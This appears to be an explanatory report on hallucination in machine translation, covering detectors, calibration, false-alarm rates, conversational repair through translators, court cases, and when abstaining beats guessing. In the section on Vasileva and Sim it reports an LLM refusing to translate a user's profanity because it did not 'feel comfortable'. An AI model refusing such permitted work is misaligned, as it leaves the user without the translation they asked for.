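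A developer can also build a detector for one language pair, as Obeysekara and Jayatilleke did for Sinhala-to-English translation in *Fact over Fiction* (October 2026). Nobody had labelled hallucinations for this pair, so they made their own examples by corrupting correct English translations. They swapped names, changed numbers, replaced words with their opposites, exchanged subject and object, or had a model rewrite the sentence loosely. They then trained a small language model to mark the false words, given the Sinhala and the English.

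On a test set in which half the translations were corrupted, the detector ranked a corrupted translation as more suspicious than a correct one 97 per cent of the time. The figure was 88 per cent for both log-probability and LaBSE. The best combination found of the three put no weight on log-probability.

They also checked whether the detector used the Sinhala. When they paired the translations with the wrong Sinhala sentences, its performance fell to chance and it flagged every correct translation. But a version trained without any Sinhala still reached 85 per cent, so the artificial errors must have left traces in the English that real hallucinations might not leave.

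The detector then flagged between 51 and 433 of 1,485 real translations, depending on the system. No one checked these flags by hand, and some are certainly wrong, because the detector tends to flag synonyms as errors. For the NLLB systems, the flags were almost unrelated to the model's confidence. If many of the flags are right, a strong system makes most of its remaining errors confidently.

### Invented details in a good sentence

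The Chinese translation in which someone buys a TV box on Tmall is harder to detect as unreliable than an unrelated sentence about hotel staff, because most of it is right and most of the scores above are averages over a whole sentence.

Average log-probability can rank a translation with an invented word above a correct one. In a constructed example, a model produces a translation of 20 tokens, giving 19 of them a probability of 0.8 and one invented word a probability of 0.05. The average log-probability is −0.36. In a correct translation of another sentence, several good wordings were possible at each step, so every chosen token had a probability of 0.6. The average is −0.51, which makes the correct translation look less reliable. Even the invented word's own probability may be high if it often follows similar text in the training data.

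Researchers call the second half of this problem underconfidence caused by ambiguity. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (2026) explains that acceptable alternatives divide the probability between them, so a low probability may only mean that there were several good ways to say the same thing.

Source contribution has a similar weakness because its usual score is also an average over all the output words. Sentence similarity compares the overall meaning of each text, which a single added fact may barely change. Repeated sampling may help if the added fact appeared by chance, but not if the model adds it every time.

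One remedy is to score each word separately. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods with XCOMET, a trained program that marks errors in a translation. On English–Italian text, XCOMET marked only 26 to 32 per cent of the tokens that a professional editor had changed, and 51 to 60 per cent of its marks were right. A lack of marks is therefore weak evidence that a passage is correct.

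XCOMET did better when Sarti and colleagues used its underlying probabilities, which let them choose a more sensitive threshold. One of the best signals from inside the translation model was how much a token's log-probability varied over ten runs with dropout. This signal roughly matched XCOMET's ordinary marks without any training on human ratings.

An LLM can read both texts and look for a specific mismatch, so in principle it should be better at finding added facts. In *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025) gave open LLMs a sentence with two translations and asked which one was the hallucination. The bad translations contained faults such as additions, wrong numbers and reversed meanings. The study covered both directions between English and German and between English and French. The better of two large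 LLMs beat a much smaller entailment model in every direction except French into English.

This test is easier than checking a single translation, because exactly one of the two is bad and the judge only has to pick which. A user normally has one translation and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it.

### Do people agree on what is wrong?

In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (October 2026) gave four LLMs the harder task of marking and classifying every error, using the same instructions as human annotators. They then compared the results with those of several people. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1, measures agreement on marked passages. The figures below are for English–German and Chinese–English, mostly in long passages.

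| What the annotators had to agree on | Two people | LLM and person (range of four models) |
|---|---|---|
| Any error in the same place | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| A major error | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| An omission | 0.36 | 0.06–0.30 |
| An addition | 0.26 | 0.11–0.21 |

The LLMs were worse than people at finding additions, but two people also agreed poorly with each other. Some of the disagreement was over trivial additions, and there would presumably be less over an obvious one, such as an invented shopping site. Still, a detector scored against one annotator's marks can't get a high score if a second annotator wouldn't. The low figures in this field therefore reflect the difficulty of defining an error as well as the weakness of the detectors.

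Three of the four models also ran with their reasoning turned off or set low, so the results may understate what LLM judges can do. Low reasoning alone is unlikely to explain one failure, though. In a set of translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic, about 60 per cent were in Modern Standard Arabic. People consistently gave these a score of zero, as instructed, but the LLMs gave them high scores despite having the same instruction.

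Comparing models with human annotations can also reveal problems in the annotations. For English–Hindi and English–Thai, Almaghout and colleagues found almost no agreement between two rounds of human annotation. One of the models agreed much better with one round than with the other, which suggested that something had gone wrong in the round with lower agreement.

### Can a model say how sure it is?

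A stated confidence of 90 per cent is useful only if about 90 per cent of the items that receive it are correct. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy in this way is well calibrated. The usual measure of the mismatch sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence and calculates:

ECE = Σ (n_i / N) × |accuracy_i − confidence_i|

Here n_i is the number of answers in group i and N is the total. ECE stands for expected calibration error, and an ECE of 0 means perfect calibration.

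*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) tested whether LLMs can state their confidence in each part of a translation. The study used Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B, two open models from 2024, on translations from English into five languages. People had marked the errors in these translations. The table compares asking the model for its confidence with reading its internal probabilities. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens.

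| Source of the confidence score | Finding errors (F1), Aya | Finding errors (F1), Llama | ECE, Aya | ECE, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.04 | 0.06 | – | – |
| Token probability | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Entropy | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Model lists doubtful passages | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Model gives each word a number | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Model gives each word a label, such as "fairly certain" | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

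Asking the models to judge their own translations worked about as well as reading the probabilities, but neither method worked well. When the models gave numerical confidence scores, they used only multiples of 0.1, so the apparent precision meant little.

Entropy's low ECE in the calibration column is compatible with its poor performance at finding errors. In much the same data, only about 5 per cent of Aya's output tokens were errors, so a program that assigned 95 per cent confidence to every token would have an ECE of almost zero without finding a single error. Besides being well calibrated, a warning system has to give different scores to good and bad passages.

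The models' stated confidence had little or no correlation with their internal confidence, so they were evidently not reporting their token probabilities. They could hardly have done so, because the researchers asked for the ratings in a separate prompt and did not tell the models that the translations were their own. The experiment is therefore closer to using an LLM as a judge than to having a system report uncertainty while it translates.

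Training can improve the internal signal. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, took about 2,000 English sentences per target language and collected up to 16 translations of each. They then trained translation LLMs so that the better translations received higher probabilities. For k translations with log-probabilities z_i and quality scores q_i, the main part of the training objective was to minimise:

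−(1/k) × Σ [(z_i − μ_z)/σ_z] × [(q_i − μ_q)/σ_q]

The μ's are averages and the σ's are standard deviations, so this is the negative of the correlation between probability and quality. Afterwards, the average log-probability matched human ratings about as well as COMETKiwi did, and sometimes better. The translations also improved.

The quality scores used in training came from a larger version of COMETKiwi, though, and the model may have learned that metric's errors too. At least the 2022 version of COMETKiwi tends to score literal translations of idioms above correct ones, so a model trained this way could become more confident in the literal translations.

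### What users of commercial services can see

Someone who uses a translation website or app normally sees only the translation. The provider runs the model on its own computers, so outsiders cannot inspect its attention, trace its source contributions or switch parts of it off. Only the provider, or someone who runs an open model themselves, can use detectors that need this access.

Token probabilities are a partial exception. According to Marashian and colleagues, closed LLMs often return them, along with the most probable alternatives, to developers who connect their own software. Developers can then calculate the log-probability and estimate the entropy, but ordinary users of the app get neither.

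The other methods work from outside the system. They compare several translations of the same input, run a similarity model or quality estimator on the result, or ask a different LLM to check it. All of these take more computation than reading a number the system has already calculated, and all except comparing translations require a second model that knows the language. Such a model may not exist for Dinka or Kanuri.

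### Why most flags are false alarms

Even an excellent detector runs into a problem of arithmetic. Suppose that 1,000 of a million translations are hallucinations. A detector catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

- It flags 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 hallucinations.
- It also flags 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990 other translations.
- Of its 10,940 flags, 950 are right, or about 9 per cent.

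If h is the share of translations that are hallucinations, r the share of hallucinations the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is r×h / (r×h + f×(1−h)). With r and f unchanged, the result depends heavily on h:

| Hallucinations per million translations | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 (the rate in HalloMTBench) | 317 | 9,997 | 3% |
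| 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

The same detector would be almost useless as a warning on ordinary text in a large language, where hallucinations are rare, but very useful in a language where one translation in ten is a hallucination. The results from *HalOmi* suggest that it would probably be less accurate in the second language, but hallucinations are so much more common there that it could still be worth having.

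About 95 per cent of the Sinhala detector's flags were right on test data that were half corrupted, but it also wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of correct translations. At that error rate, only about 2 per cent of its flags would be right if one real translation in 1,000 were a hallucination. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke warn that thresholds set on balanced data do not carry over to real output.

If one translation in 1,000 is a hallucination, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to below 0.1 per cent for half the flags to be correct. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate, but the detector then misses more hallucinations, probably partial ones first.

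A false alarm does less harm if the flagged translation has some other error. Many of the translations that log-probability flagged in the German–English data were not hallucinations but were still wrong, and a user would want to know about those too.

### Translating again

The harm from false alarms depends on what the system does after it flags a translation. If it showed users ten unnecessary warnings for each useful one, they would probably learn to ignore the warnings. But it can also respond to a flag by translating the sentence again, which takes little compute and needs no attention from the user.

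Guerreiro and colleagues tested this on 200 translations that log-probability had flagged. For each, they generated ten new versions with dropout and used COMET-QE to choose the best. The share of correct translations rose from 33 to 85 per cent, and the share of hallucinations fell by about two-thirds. Almost all the correct translations that had been wrongly flagged stayed correct.

COMET-QE had been one of the worst detectors, but it worked well for choosing among the new versions. A detector has to compare translations of different sentences, while here COMET-QE only had to rank translations of the same sentence. Dale and colleagues later got similar results by choosing the version with the highest source contribution, so a system can both detect a hallucination and choose a replacement without a second model.

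In the constructed example with 10,940 flags, producing ten new versions of each flagged translation would add about 109,000 translations to the original million, or 11 per cent more work. That is a modest increase for removing most of the hallucinations the detector finds.

The method's success also shows that in most cases the model was able to translate the sentence and had gone wrong only on that attempt. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to replace, although they were the easiest to detect. For a word the model has never learned, such as *Frumsel*, ten new attempts will produce ten more guesses. If the versions differ only in how they render that word, the system has at least located the part it cannot translate.

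## What happens to a conversation when the translation fails?

If neither the system nor a separate detector catches a bad translation, the people using it may still notice. Someone reading a translated web page can only believe or doubt the text, but someone in a conversation can ask the other person what they meant. Speakers of the same language constantly ask such questions, which clear up many misunderstandings, but machine translation interferes with most of the ways they ask them.

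### How speakers establish that they understand each other

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) argue that what someone says in a conversation becomes part of what two people jointly know only through a process called grounding. The speaker presents an utterance, and the listener accepts it by giving some evidence of having understood. The process ends when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose.

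In one real exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. Barbara is unsure about the end of the question, and repeating it shows Alan which part to confirm.

People also look for positive evidence that they have been understood, not just for signs of trouble. An "uh huh", a nod, continued attention or a relevant reply is often enough. They look for stronger evidence when the exact wording matters. Callers to British directory enquiries, for example, repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70 per cent of the time.

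Repair is the process by which speakers notice and fix a misunderstanding. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a survey of twelve languages in which someone began a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. Speakers prefer to notice and correct their own mistakes. Clark and Brennan point out that this usually takes less work, because a correction started by the listener needs extra turns.

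### What translation hides from both speakers

A speaker cannot notice a translation error in this way, because the error arises after the speaker has finished, in a language the speaker may not be able to read. Only the listener sees the result, and the listener has a reason to ask about it only if it looks wrong.

The listener's question then has to pass through the translator too. In a constructed example, a German tenant writes *Das Schloss klemmt* ("The lock is jammed"). *Schloss* can also mean "castle", and the landlord reads "The castle is stuck." The landlord asks "Which castle?", which reaches the tenant as *Welches Schloss?* The tenant takes this as a sensible question about which lock and answers "the one on the front door". Like Barbara, the landlord repeated the doubtful word, but the second translation turned it back into the correct German word, so the tenant, the only person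 who could have corrected the error, didn't see it.

Translation can also make a speaker think they have been misunderstood when they haven't. For example, an English speaker mentions a mug, a German speaker reads *Becher* and repeats it to check, and the system translates it back as "beaker".

Clark and Brennan compare seven media, from face-to-face conversation to letters, by eight properties, such as whether the partners can see each other or reread old messages. In all seven media both partners have the same words, so the eight properties don't include this one. In a translated chat, both people can scroll back to reread old messages, but each sees a different text.

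A system that translates each message separately may translate the same expression differently each time, so a "mug" that later becomes a "cup" can look like a second object. Yamashita, Inaba and colleagues (2009) argue that listeners in a group need to establish shared understanding with each other as well as with the speaker, and that it helps if they can follow the exchanges between the speaker and the other listeners. They can't easily do this if they all read different languages.

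### Matching figures through a translator

*Effects of machine translation on collaborative work* (Yamashita and Ishida, 2006) reports the best-known experiment on these problems. Its predictions drew on *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), which describes how two people agree on what to call something. One person offers a phrase, and they repair, expand or replace it until both accept it. The phrase normally gets shorter when they refer to the same thing again.

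Yamashita and Ishida had eight pairs of people from China, Korea and Japan identify figures over a machine-translated chat system. They found that people could not reliably echo each other's terms, because a term might come back from translation as a different one. People also could not safely shorten a description, because the system did not translate terms consistently.

The numbers are in a Japanese conference paper, *翻訳機を介して相互理解を構築するときの難点について* (2006), which appears to describe the same experiment. Each pair matched ten abstract figures, then matched the same ten in a new order. They did this first in English, a second language for everyone, and then, with new figures, in their own languages through the translator.

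The shortest way to identify a figure is for one person to name it and the other to accept. In the first round, about 20 per cent of identifications went this way in both conditions. In the second round, the share rose to 70 per cent in English but only 40 per cent with the translator. The messages changed accordingly:

| Share of messages that | English, round 1 | English, round 2 | Translated, round 1 | Translated, round 2 |
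|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the figure | 35% | 15% | 44% | 36% |
| Name it with a short term | 6% | 31% | 3% | 14% |
| Ask or check | 15% | 9% | 13% | 10% |
| Agree | 39% | 44% | 36% | 40% |
| Report not understanding | 2% | 0% | 3% | 1% |

People using the translator kept describing figures they had already identified. In 80 per cent of their second-round references, they reused the wording that had worked before or kept a distinctive piece of it, compared with 39 per cent in English. Reusing wording was a sensible way to avoid a new mistranslation, but it was slow.

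Yamashita and Ishida had also expected people to ask and check more often when using the translator, because they would be unsure whether they had understood. The table shows no such increase. This is only weak evidence that people often fail to notice bad translations. The figures are shares, so the number of questions may still have risen if the translated conversations were longer. The extra description may also have answered some questions before anyone asked them.

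The experiment was small and the translator was poor by today's standards. Everyone used English first, but that order is unlikely to explain the difference, because practice should have helped them in the translated rounds. An LLM translator given the earlier messages should keep its terms more consistent, but neither person would see the translation the other received.

### Speech translation in meetings

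In *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings*, Čechovič, Komorníková and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers in online meetings to talk to each other through a translation system, without using any language they shared. Whisper translated the speech into English, and a small version of NLLB-200 translated the English into the other participants' languages.

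Two annotators looked for misunderstandings in 14 two-person meetings, and both examined most of the meetings. Together they marked 222 misunderstandings, or about nine per annotator per meeting. They attributed 36.5 per cent to translation or transcription errors, 19.4 per cent to technical faults and 14.4 per cent to delays. The other 29.7 per cent could have occurred in a single language.

In 43 per cent of the 222 cases, the speakers showed no sign of noticing. The figure was 36 per cent in meetings with a Czech speaker and 53 per cent in the others. Čechovič and colleagues suggest that shared background may explain this, since many of the Czech meetings were between a professor and his students. People who know what their partner is likely to say are more likely to spot a sentence that doesn't fit.

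The study does not break these figures down by cause, so it can't show whether translation errors went unnoticed more often than other problems. The annotators also worked from corrected English translations rather than the text each participant had read on screen, so they may have missed errors that left no trace in the conversation. If so, the true share of unnoticed misunderstandings is higher than reported.

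The participants' comments show how translation can damage the repair process. The system mistranslated the phrases people use to manage a conversation, such as a question about who should speak first, and sometimes the result looked like a new topic. It also confused questions with statements. Some participants reported that it produced short affirmative sentences in response to any sound. These hallucinations are especially awkward because a speaker would take a "yes" that nobody said as evidence that the other person had understood.

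An LLM could in principle detect misunderstandings that the speakers miss. Čechovič and colleagues counted 122 misunderstandings that Gemini 1.5 Pro found, 137 that it missed, and 36 false alarms. It therefore found 47 per cent of the misunderstandings, and 77 per cent of its flags were correct. (The paper's text swaps these two percentages.) Gemini 1.5 is now an old model, so a current one might well do better.

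### What the sender believes

*OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026) studied the sender's side using 1,738 short spoken messages from 174 people. Each sender read out a scripted request in English, such as one for a pharmacy or a hotel, and one of four systems translated it into Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker then answered up to ten questions about the message using only the translation, and a bilingual checker marked the answers and scored the translation.

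The senders rated their satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the translation, each from 1 to 5. They did this first with only the Portuguese text, which they could not read, and again after learning how the reader had done. The table shows the average of the three ratings.

| Senders | Before learning the result | After | Messages rated 4 or higher afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Americans | 4.06 | 3.87 | 66% |
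| Black Americans | 3.68 | 3.48 | 49% |
| Hindi speakers | 3.76 | 3.35 | 43% |

All three groups had been too optimistic, though not by much on average. The drop was largest for the Hindi speakers, whose translations the bilingual checkers had scored lowest. Before learning the result, the Hindi speakers had rated their translations about as highly as the Black Americans had, so they apparently had no way of telling that theirs were worse.

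The final ratings correlated more strongly with the share of questions the reader had answered correctly (0.63) than with the checker's overall score for the translation (0.56). Senders evidently cared most about whether the main facts had reached the reader. In real life there is no comprehension test, so they would have to judge this from the reply.

The study covers single messages, so it does not show whether the two people could have repaired the errors. The recordings were also clean and scripted, so the systems probably did better than they would in real conversations. *LINC* (2025), a study of a tool for multilingual meetings, reports that background noise caused errors that often interrupted the conversation.

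### Does garbled output prompt repair?

Researchers and users often assume that a garbled translation does less harm than a fluent but false one, because it prompts someone to ask what was meant. In the neighbour's note, for example, a reader would probably ask about "Frumsel" but not about "parasol".

If this is right, fluent errors should go unnoticed, and people should notice garbled output and do something about it. The evidence is better for the first prediction than for the second.

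Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, tested how disfluent and misleading translations affect trust. They showed American adults machine translations of five news passages and analysed 89 responses. The fourth translation was disfluent for one group, fluent but misleading for another, and good for a third. The other four were good and the same for everyone. After each translation, participants rated their trust in the system, read a human translation of the same passage and rated their trust again.

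Average trust fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the disfluent translation, then recovered as soon as the next good one appeared. After the misleading translation it fell by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw only good translations. Reading the human version did not lower people's opinion of the misleading translation, which they rated 3.00 on average before and 3.11 after.

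The experiment had one example of each error and only 28 people in the misleading group, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Martindale and Carpuat did not check whether participants had understood the human translation, and some may never have realised that the machine translation was misleading. The disfluent passage was extremely hard to read, and half of the people who answered every other comprehension question correctly got the question about it wrong.

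A larger study by some of the same researchers gives mixed support. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. The visitors had to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the building. For each of four Spanish messages, they saw an English translation, rated it, and chose which of two photographs showed the place described. They then learned whether they were right.

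The second and third translations contained errors of a different kind for each of three groups. One group got awkward wording, such as "a bristle instrument" for a string instrument. Another got errors of meaning that did not affect the choice of photograph, and the last got errors of meaning that did. In that last group, *Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas* ("I stepped on letters and signs in many languages") became "Write letters and signs of many languages." The right photograph showed a floor covered in characters, while the wrong one showed notes that visitors had written.

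People who knew Spanish well noticed every kind of error. Those with some Spanish noticed the awkward wording but not the errors of meaning, much as one would expect from the earlier study. The 63 people with no Spanish did not reliably notice even the awkward wording, although English speakers could detect it from the English alone. Perhaps they assumed that odd English was normal for a translation, or that the fault was in the original. Xiao and colleagues concluded that people without Spanish often relied on bad translations because they didn't know how else to decide, rather than because they believed them.

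The results for trust also differed this time. On a five-point scale, willingness to use the translator again averaged 2.81 after awkward wording, 2.90 after errors of meaning that led people to the wrong photograph, and 3.00 after errors of meaning that did not. The two lower averages differed significantly from the highest, but not from each other. A fluent error can therefore reduce trust about as much as awkward wording, if people learn that it misled them. The differences are small, though, and people in a conversation rarely get such prompt feedback.

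Both studies measured what people thought of a translation when they had nobody to ask. Conversations are less well covered. In *Understanding and Being Understood*, Robertson and Díaz (2022) collected 19 role-played chats about housing and jobs between speakers of English and of Spanish, Farsi, Igbo or Tagalog. Xiao and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people use fluency as a rule of thumb for overall quality. This rule gives them a reason to question garbled text, but it also leads them to accept fluent errors. A direct test would plant garbled and fluent errors in live translated conversations and count how often each led to a question.

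### An arrest and two searches

One police case shows what can happen when someone acts on a translation without checking it. In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer on Facebook, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him and questioned him for several hours. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), a post on a professional interpreter's blog, recounts the case and adds that, according to reports at the time, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the caption before the arrest. Martindale and Carpuat also mention the case, citing *Haaretz*.

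The error was probably a mistranslation, since the system replaced one short phrase with another. But one could also argue that the system invented the threat, since nothing in a greeting suggests violence. In either case, nothing in the output indicated that the translation might be wrong. Context normally helps people catch errors, but here the bulldozer made the threat more believable because attackers had used bulldozers before.

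The same blog post describes the other two cases, both traffic stops. In Kansas in September 2017, a state trooper used Google Translate to ask Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke little English, for permission to search his car. The Spanish translation, *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, is closer to "Can I look for the car?" Cruz-Zamora agreed, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. A federal court excluded the evidence in 2018 because his consent had not been clear enough.

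The error was an ordinary mistranslation of one verb, with no invented content. In Clark and Brennan's account, a fitting answer is good evidence that the listener has understood the question. But "yes" fits a request to look for a car as well as a request to search one, so the trooper had no reason to suspect a problem from the answer alone.

In the second stop, in Pennsylvania in December 2018, the failure was obvious. A trooper and a Spanish-speaking driver, Vismani Canales Carmenates, passed a phone with Google Translate back and forth. The app left some of the driver's long answers untranslated and turned another into a string of words that included "a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". The trooper continued and obtained what he took to be consent to search the luggage and the car. He had professionally translated Spanish consent forms in his vehicle but did not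 use them. The courts excluded this evidence too, and an appeal court upheld the decision in 2021.

The bear may have been invented, but without the Spanish we can't tell whether the app hallucinated it, misheard the driver or mistranslated a word. The missing answers were omissions. Of the three cases, this is the only one in which the output alone made it clear that something had gone wrong, yet this still did not lead to an adequate repair. Visible failure makes repair possible, but someone with the power to stop the conversation also has to want the repair. Here the trooper wanted to continue, and the driver had little power to insist on an interpreter.

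Government offices now use machine translation on a much larger scale. The Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026) announced a tool for its civil servants in June. In November, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reported many errors in the tool's first six months. These errors do not by themselves show that anyone was harmed or that the tool invented content. Mistakes between English and French are also relatively easy to catch, because many Canadian civil servants can read both languages.

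Documented cases are a poor guide to which errors do the most harm. The worker's arrest and the two searches left public records, and someone had a strong reason to check the original words. If a patient takes the wrong dose because of a fluent mistranslation, the patient and doctor may never learn that the translation caused the mistake.

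## When is it better to copy, annotate, ask or refuse than to guess?

A translation system should not guess when the risk of error is too high for the harm an error could do. A wrong drug dose can kill someone, so guessing one requires more certainty than guessing the name of a dessert on a menu, where a mistake does little harm. Common evaluations of translation systems don't account for this difference. They count a message saying the text can't be translated as a failure, sometimes in the same category as invented text.

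### How evaluations treat a visible failure

In HalloMTBench, Wu and colleagues count untranslated text as hallucination, so a copied sentence is in the same category as an invented purchase on Tmall. They tested 17 models with a prompt that ended "Provide only the translation", so a model that added a remark about a doubtful word would have broken that instruction.

In their study of pandemic information, Bansal and colleagues likewise counted refusals as failed outputs. When they scored a model on the languages it supported, they kept its refusals in the data and compared each one with the human translation as though it were an attempted translation.

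There is a good case for scoring this way. Someone who asks for a translation and gets the Dinka back unchanged is no better off. If refusals were not penalised, a system could avoid every error by refusing every difficult sentence. Many refusals are also needless. When the 2023 version of ChatGPT failed to translate, it usually succeeded on another attempt. Bansal and colleagues wanted to know which systems an aid agency could use for a language, so for their purpose a refusal is a failure.

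One objection to scoring a system with a single count is that it mixes up whether the system produced a translation with whether that translation would mislead someone. An aid worker who learns that the model can't translate the language can look for an interpreter, but one who reads an invented line about prayer instead of "You have a fever" may not realise that they need one. An evaluation could report both the share of sentences translated and the share of those translations that are misleading. Needless refusals would still lower the first figure, but a system could no longer improve its results by inventing text.

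### What LLMs add, and what they refuse

Refusals and helpful notes also count as errors in commercial translation. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Lisa Vasileva and Karin Sim of the translation company Language Weaver sort overgeneration into four types:

| Type | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory | Extreme repetition | The Italian word *aspetta* ("wait") over and over |
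| Detached | All or almost all of the output is absent from the source | An apology for not translating the text |
| Partially detached | A fluent output with a chunk of extra text | "Translation into Italian:" before the translation |
| Minimally detached | A largely correct translation with a couple of extra words | A country that the source did not name |

In the last example, an English sentence called the acceleration of "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" a grave threat to peace. The Dutch translation attributed the programme to North Korea. The model may have guessed correctly which country "its" referred to, but a Dutch reader would think that the author had named it. Vasileva and Sim warn that this could be politically insensitive.

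The observed refusals concerned vulgar language, threats and copyrighted material. One user had sworn about a file that would not open. The model refused, with the explanation that it did not "feel comfortable" translating strong profanity, and offered to translate a politer version. It had clearly understood the sentence, so the refusal did not prevent a mistranslation. A test that counts only refusals would not distinguish this case from one where the model refuses because it cannot translate Dinka.

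Given the fraction "1/3", the model remarked that no translation was needed and gave a Japanese version in case the user wanted one. Vasileva and Sim also class this reply as detached, and they call such replies "technically incorrect outputs". Neither this remark nor the refusal is a hallucination in the sense used here, since neither presents invented content as a translation.

Some additions improve a translation. Human translators often spell out what the original readers would have understood, a practice called explicitation. The LLMs expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales" and "DOJ" to the Italian for "Department of Justice". They translated "A&E" as the Italian term for an emergency room, and "Al's was around the corner" as "Al's *shop* was around the corner".

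With both Al's shop and North Korea, the model stated something that the English had left implicit. Such an addition is helpful only if the context supports it; otherwise it is an invention. If Al's were a bar, the word "shop" would be false. A detector that reads one sentence at a time can't always tell whether the context supports an addition.

Vasileva and Sim tested two detectors. The first is a quality estimator trained on about 850,000 translations, then on artificial examples of overgeneration. The second, CheckAlign, uses a program to match words in the source with words in the translation, and flags any run of two or more translated words without a match. Each cell below gives the share of flags that were right, then the share of overgenerations the detector found.

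| Test set | Quality estimator | CheckAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Competition translations, mostly refusals and explanations | 86% / 80% | 89% / 100% |
| Additions reported during automatic post-editing | 100% / 36% | 95% / 95% |
| Examples from the company's development work | 98% / 54% | 20% / 34% |
| Additions of a few words, English–Italian | 100% / 18% | 22% / 77% |
| All seven test sets | 98% / 33% | 75% / 77% |

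Flagging anything that either detector caught raised the share of overgenerations found to 88 per cent, and 77 per cent of those flags were right. These figures somewhat overstate performance, because 695 of the 1,483 overgenerations were artificial examples with a stock phrase such as "Sure! Here is a possible translation in Italian:", and CheckAlign found all 695.

Small additions are the hardest to detect. Of the 22 in the Italian set, the quality estimator found four. CheckAlign found 17, but it also flagged 59 translations that the annotators had not marked. The five additions it missed were each a single word, such as "breathtaking" added to a plain sea view. Flagging single unmatched words would have caught these but produced too many false alarms.

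Only three of the 59 false alarms were strictly cases of explicitation. In others, the word-matching program failed on ordinary differences between the languages, such as an English "get" that takes three words in Italian. Neither detector distinguished useful additions from harmful ones. The quality estimator missed most small additions, and CheckAlign checks only for unmatched words, whether or not they help the reader. Vasileva and Sim made this set from 2023 LLM translations, but their examples of good explicitation come from 2025, so useful additions may be a larger share of the flags now.

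### When is a guess worth the risk?

Suppose that a correct guess scores 1 point, a marked gap scores 0, and a wrong guess loses c points, where c measures how much harm it does compared with the benefit of a right one. If p is the probability that the guess is right, the average score for guessing is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

Suppose a guess has probability p of being right, and a wrong guess does c times as much harm as a right one does good. If not guessing has a value of 0, guessing is better on average only when p > c / (1 + c). When c is 4, for example, the system should guess only if it is more than 80 per cent likely to be right.

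This is the threshold that Kalai and colleagues proposed for test instructions, expressed in terms of harm. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the general idea to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should reject a case instead of labelling it.

The values of c in this table are made up, but they show how quickly the threshold rises:

| Unknown item | Reader | c | Guess only if the chance of being right exceeds |
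|---|---|---|---|
| Dessert on a menu | Eats anything | 0.25 | 20% |
| Dessert on a menu | Has a severe nut allergy | 99 | 99% |
| Dose on a medicine label | Patient | 999 | 99.9% |

A system that is 40 per cent sure of the dessert should guess for the first diner, because guessing gains 0.25 points on average. A system that is 95 per cent sure of the patient's dose would lose 49 points on average by guessing, so it should leave a marked gap. The two diners are reading the same menu, and the system cannot tell which of them is holding the phone. No single threshold would suit both, so the user or the organisation that deploys the system must be able to set it.

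The rule can also help decide whether to offer a language. If a share p of translations is usable, translating is better than refusing only while c, the harm of a bad translation divided by the benefit of a good one, is below p / (1 − p). In the human ratings collected by Bansal and colleagues, 95 to 100 per cent of Microsoft's translations from Hindi would have conveyed the necessary information. The limit is therefore at least 19, so offering Hindi makes sense even if a bad translation does much more harm than a good one does good. Gemini's figure was 81 per cent for Lingala, which gives a limit of about 4, and 19 to 33 per cent for Dinka, which gives a limit of less than 0.5.

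This calculation is rough because it treats every translation below the usable level as equally harmful. But it supports refusing to translate Dinka health information unless someone can check the translation or a mistake would be almost harmless.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule allows only a full guess or a gap, but a translator usually has other choices. Suppose a German menu lists *Saibling*, a fish called char in English. The system assigns a 60 per cent probability to "char" but a 98 per cent probability to the word meaning some kind of fish. A wrong answer loses 1 point, and "a kind of fish" earns 0.6 points if correct.

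| Output | Average score |
|---|---|
| "char" | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 |
| Marked gap | 0 |
| "a kind of fish" | 0.98 × 0.6 − 0.02 = 0.57 |

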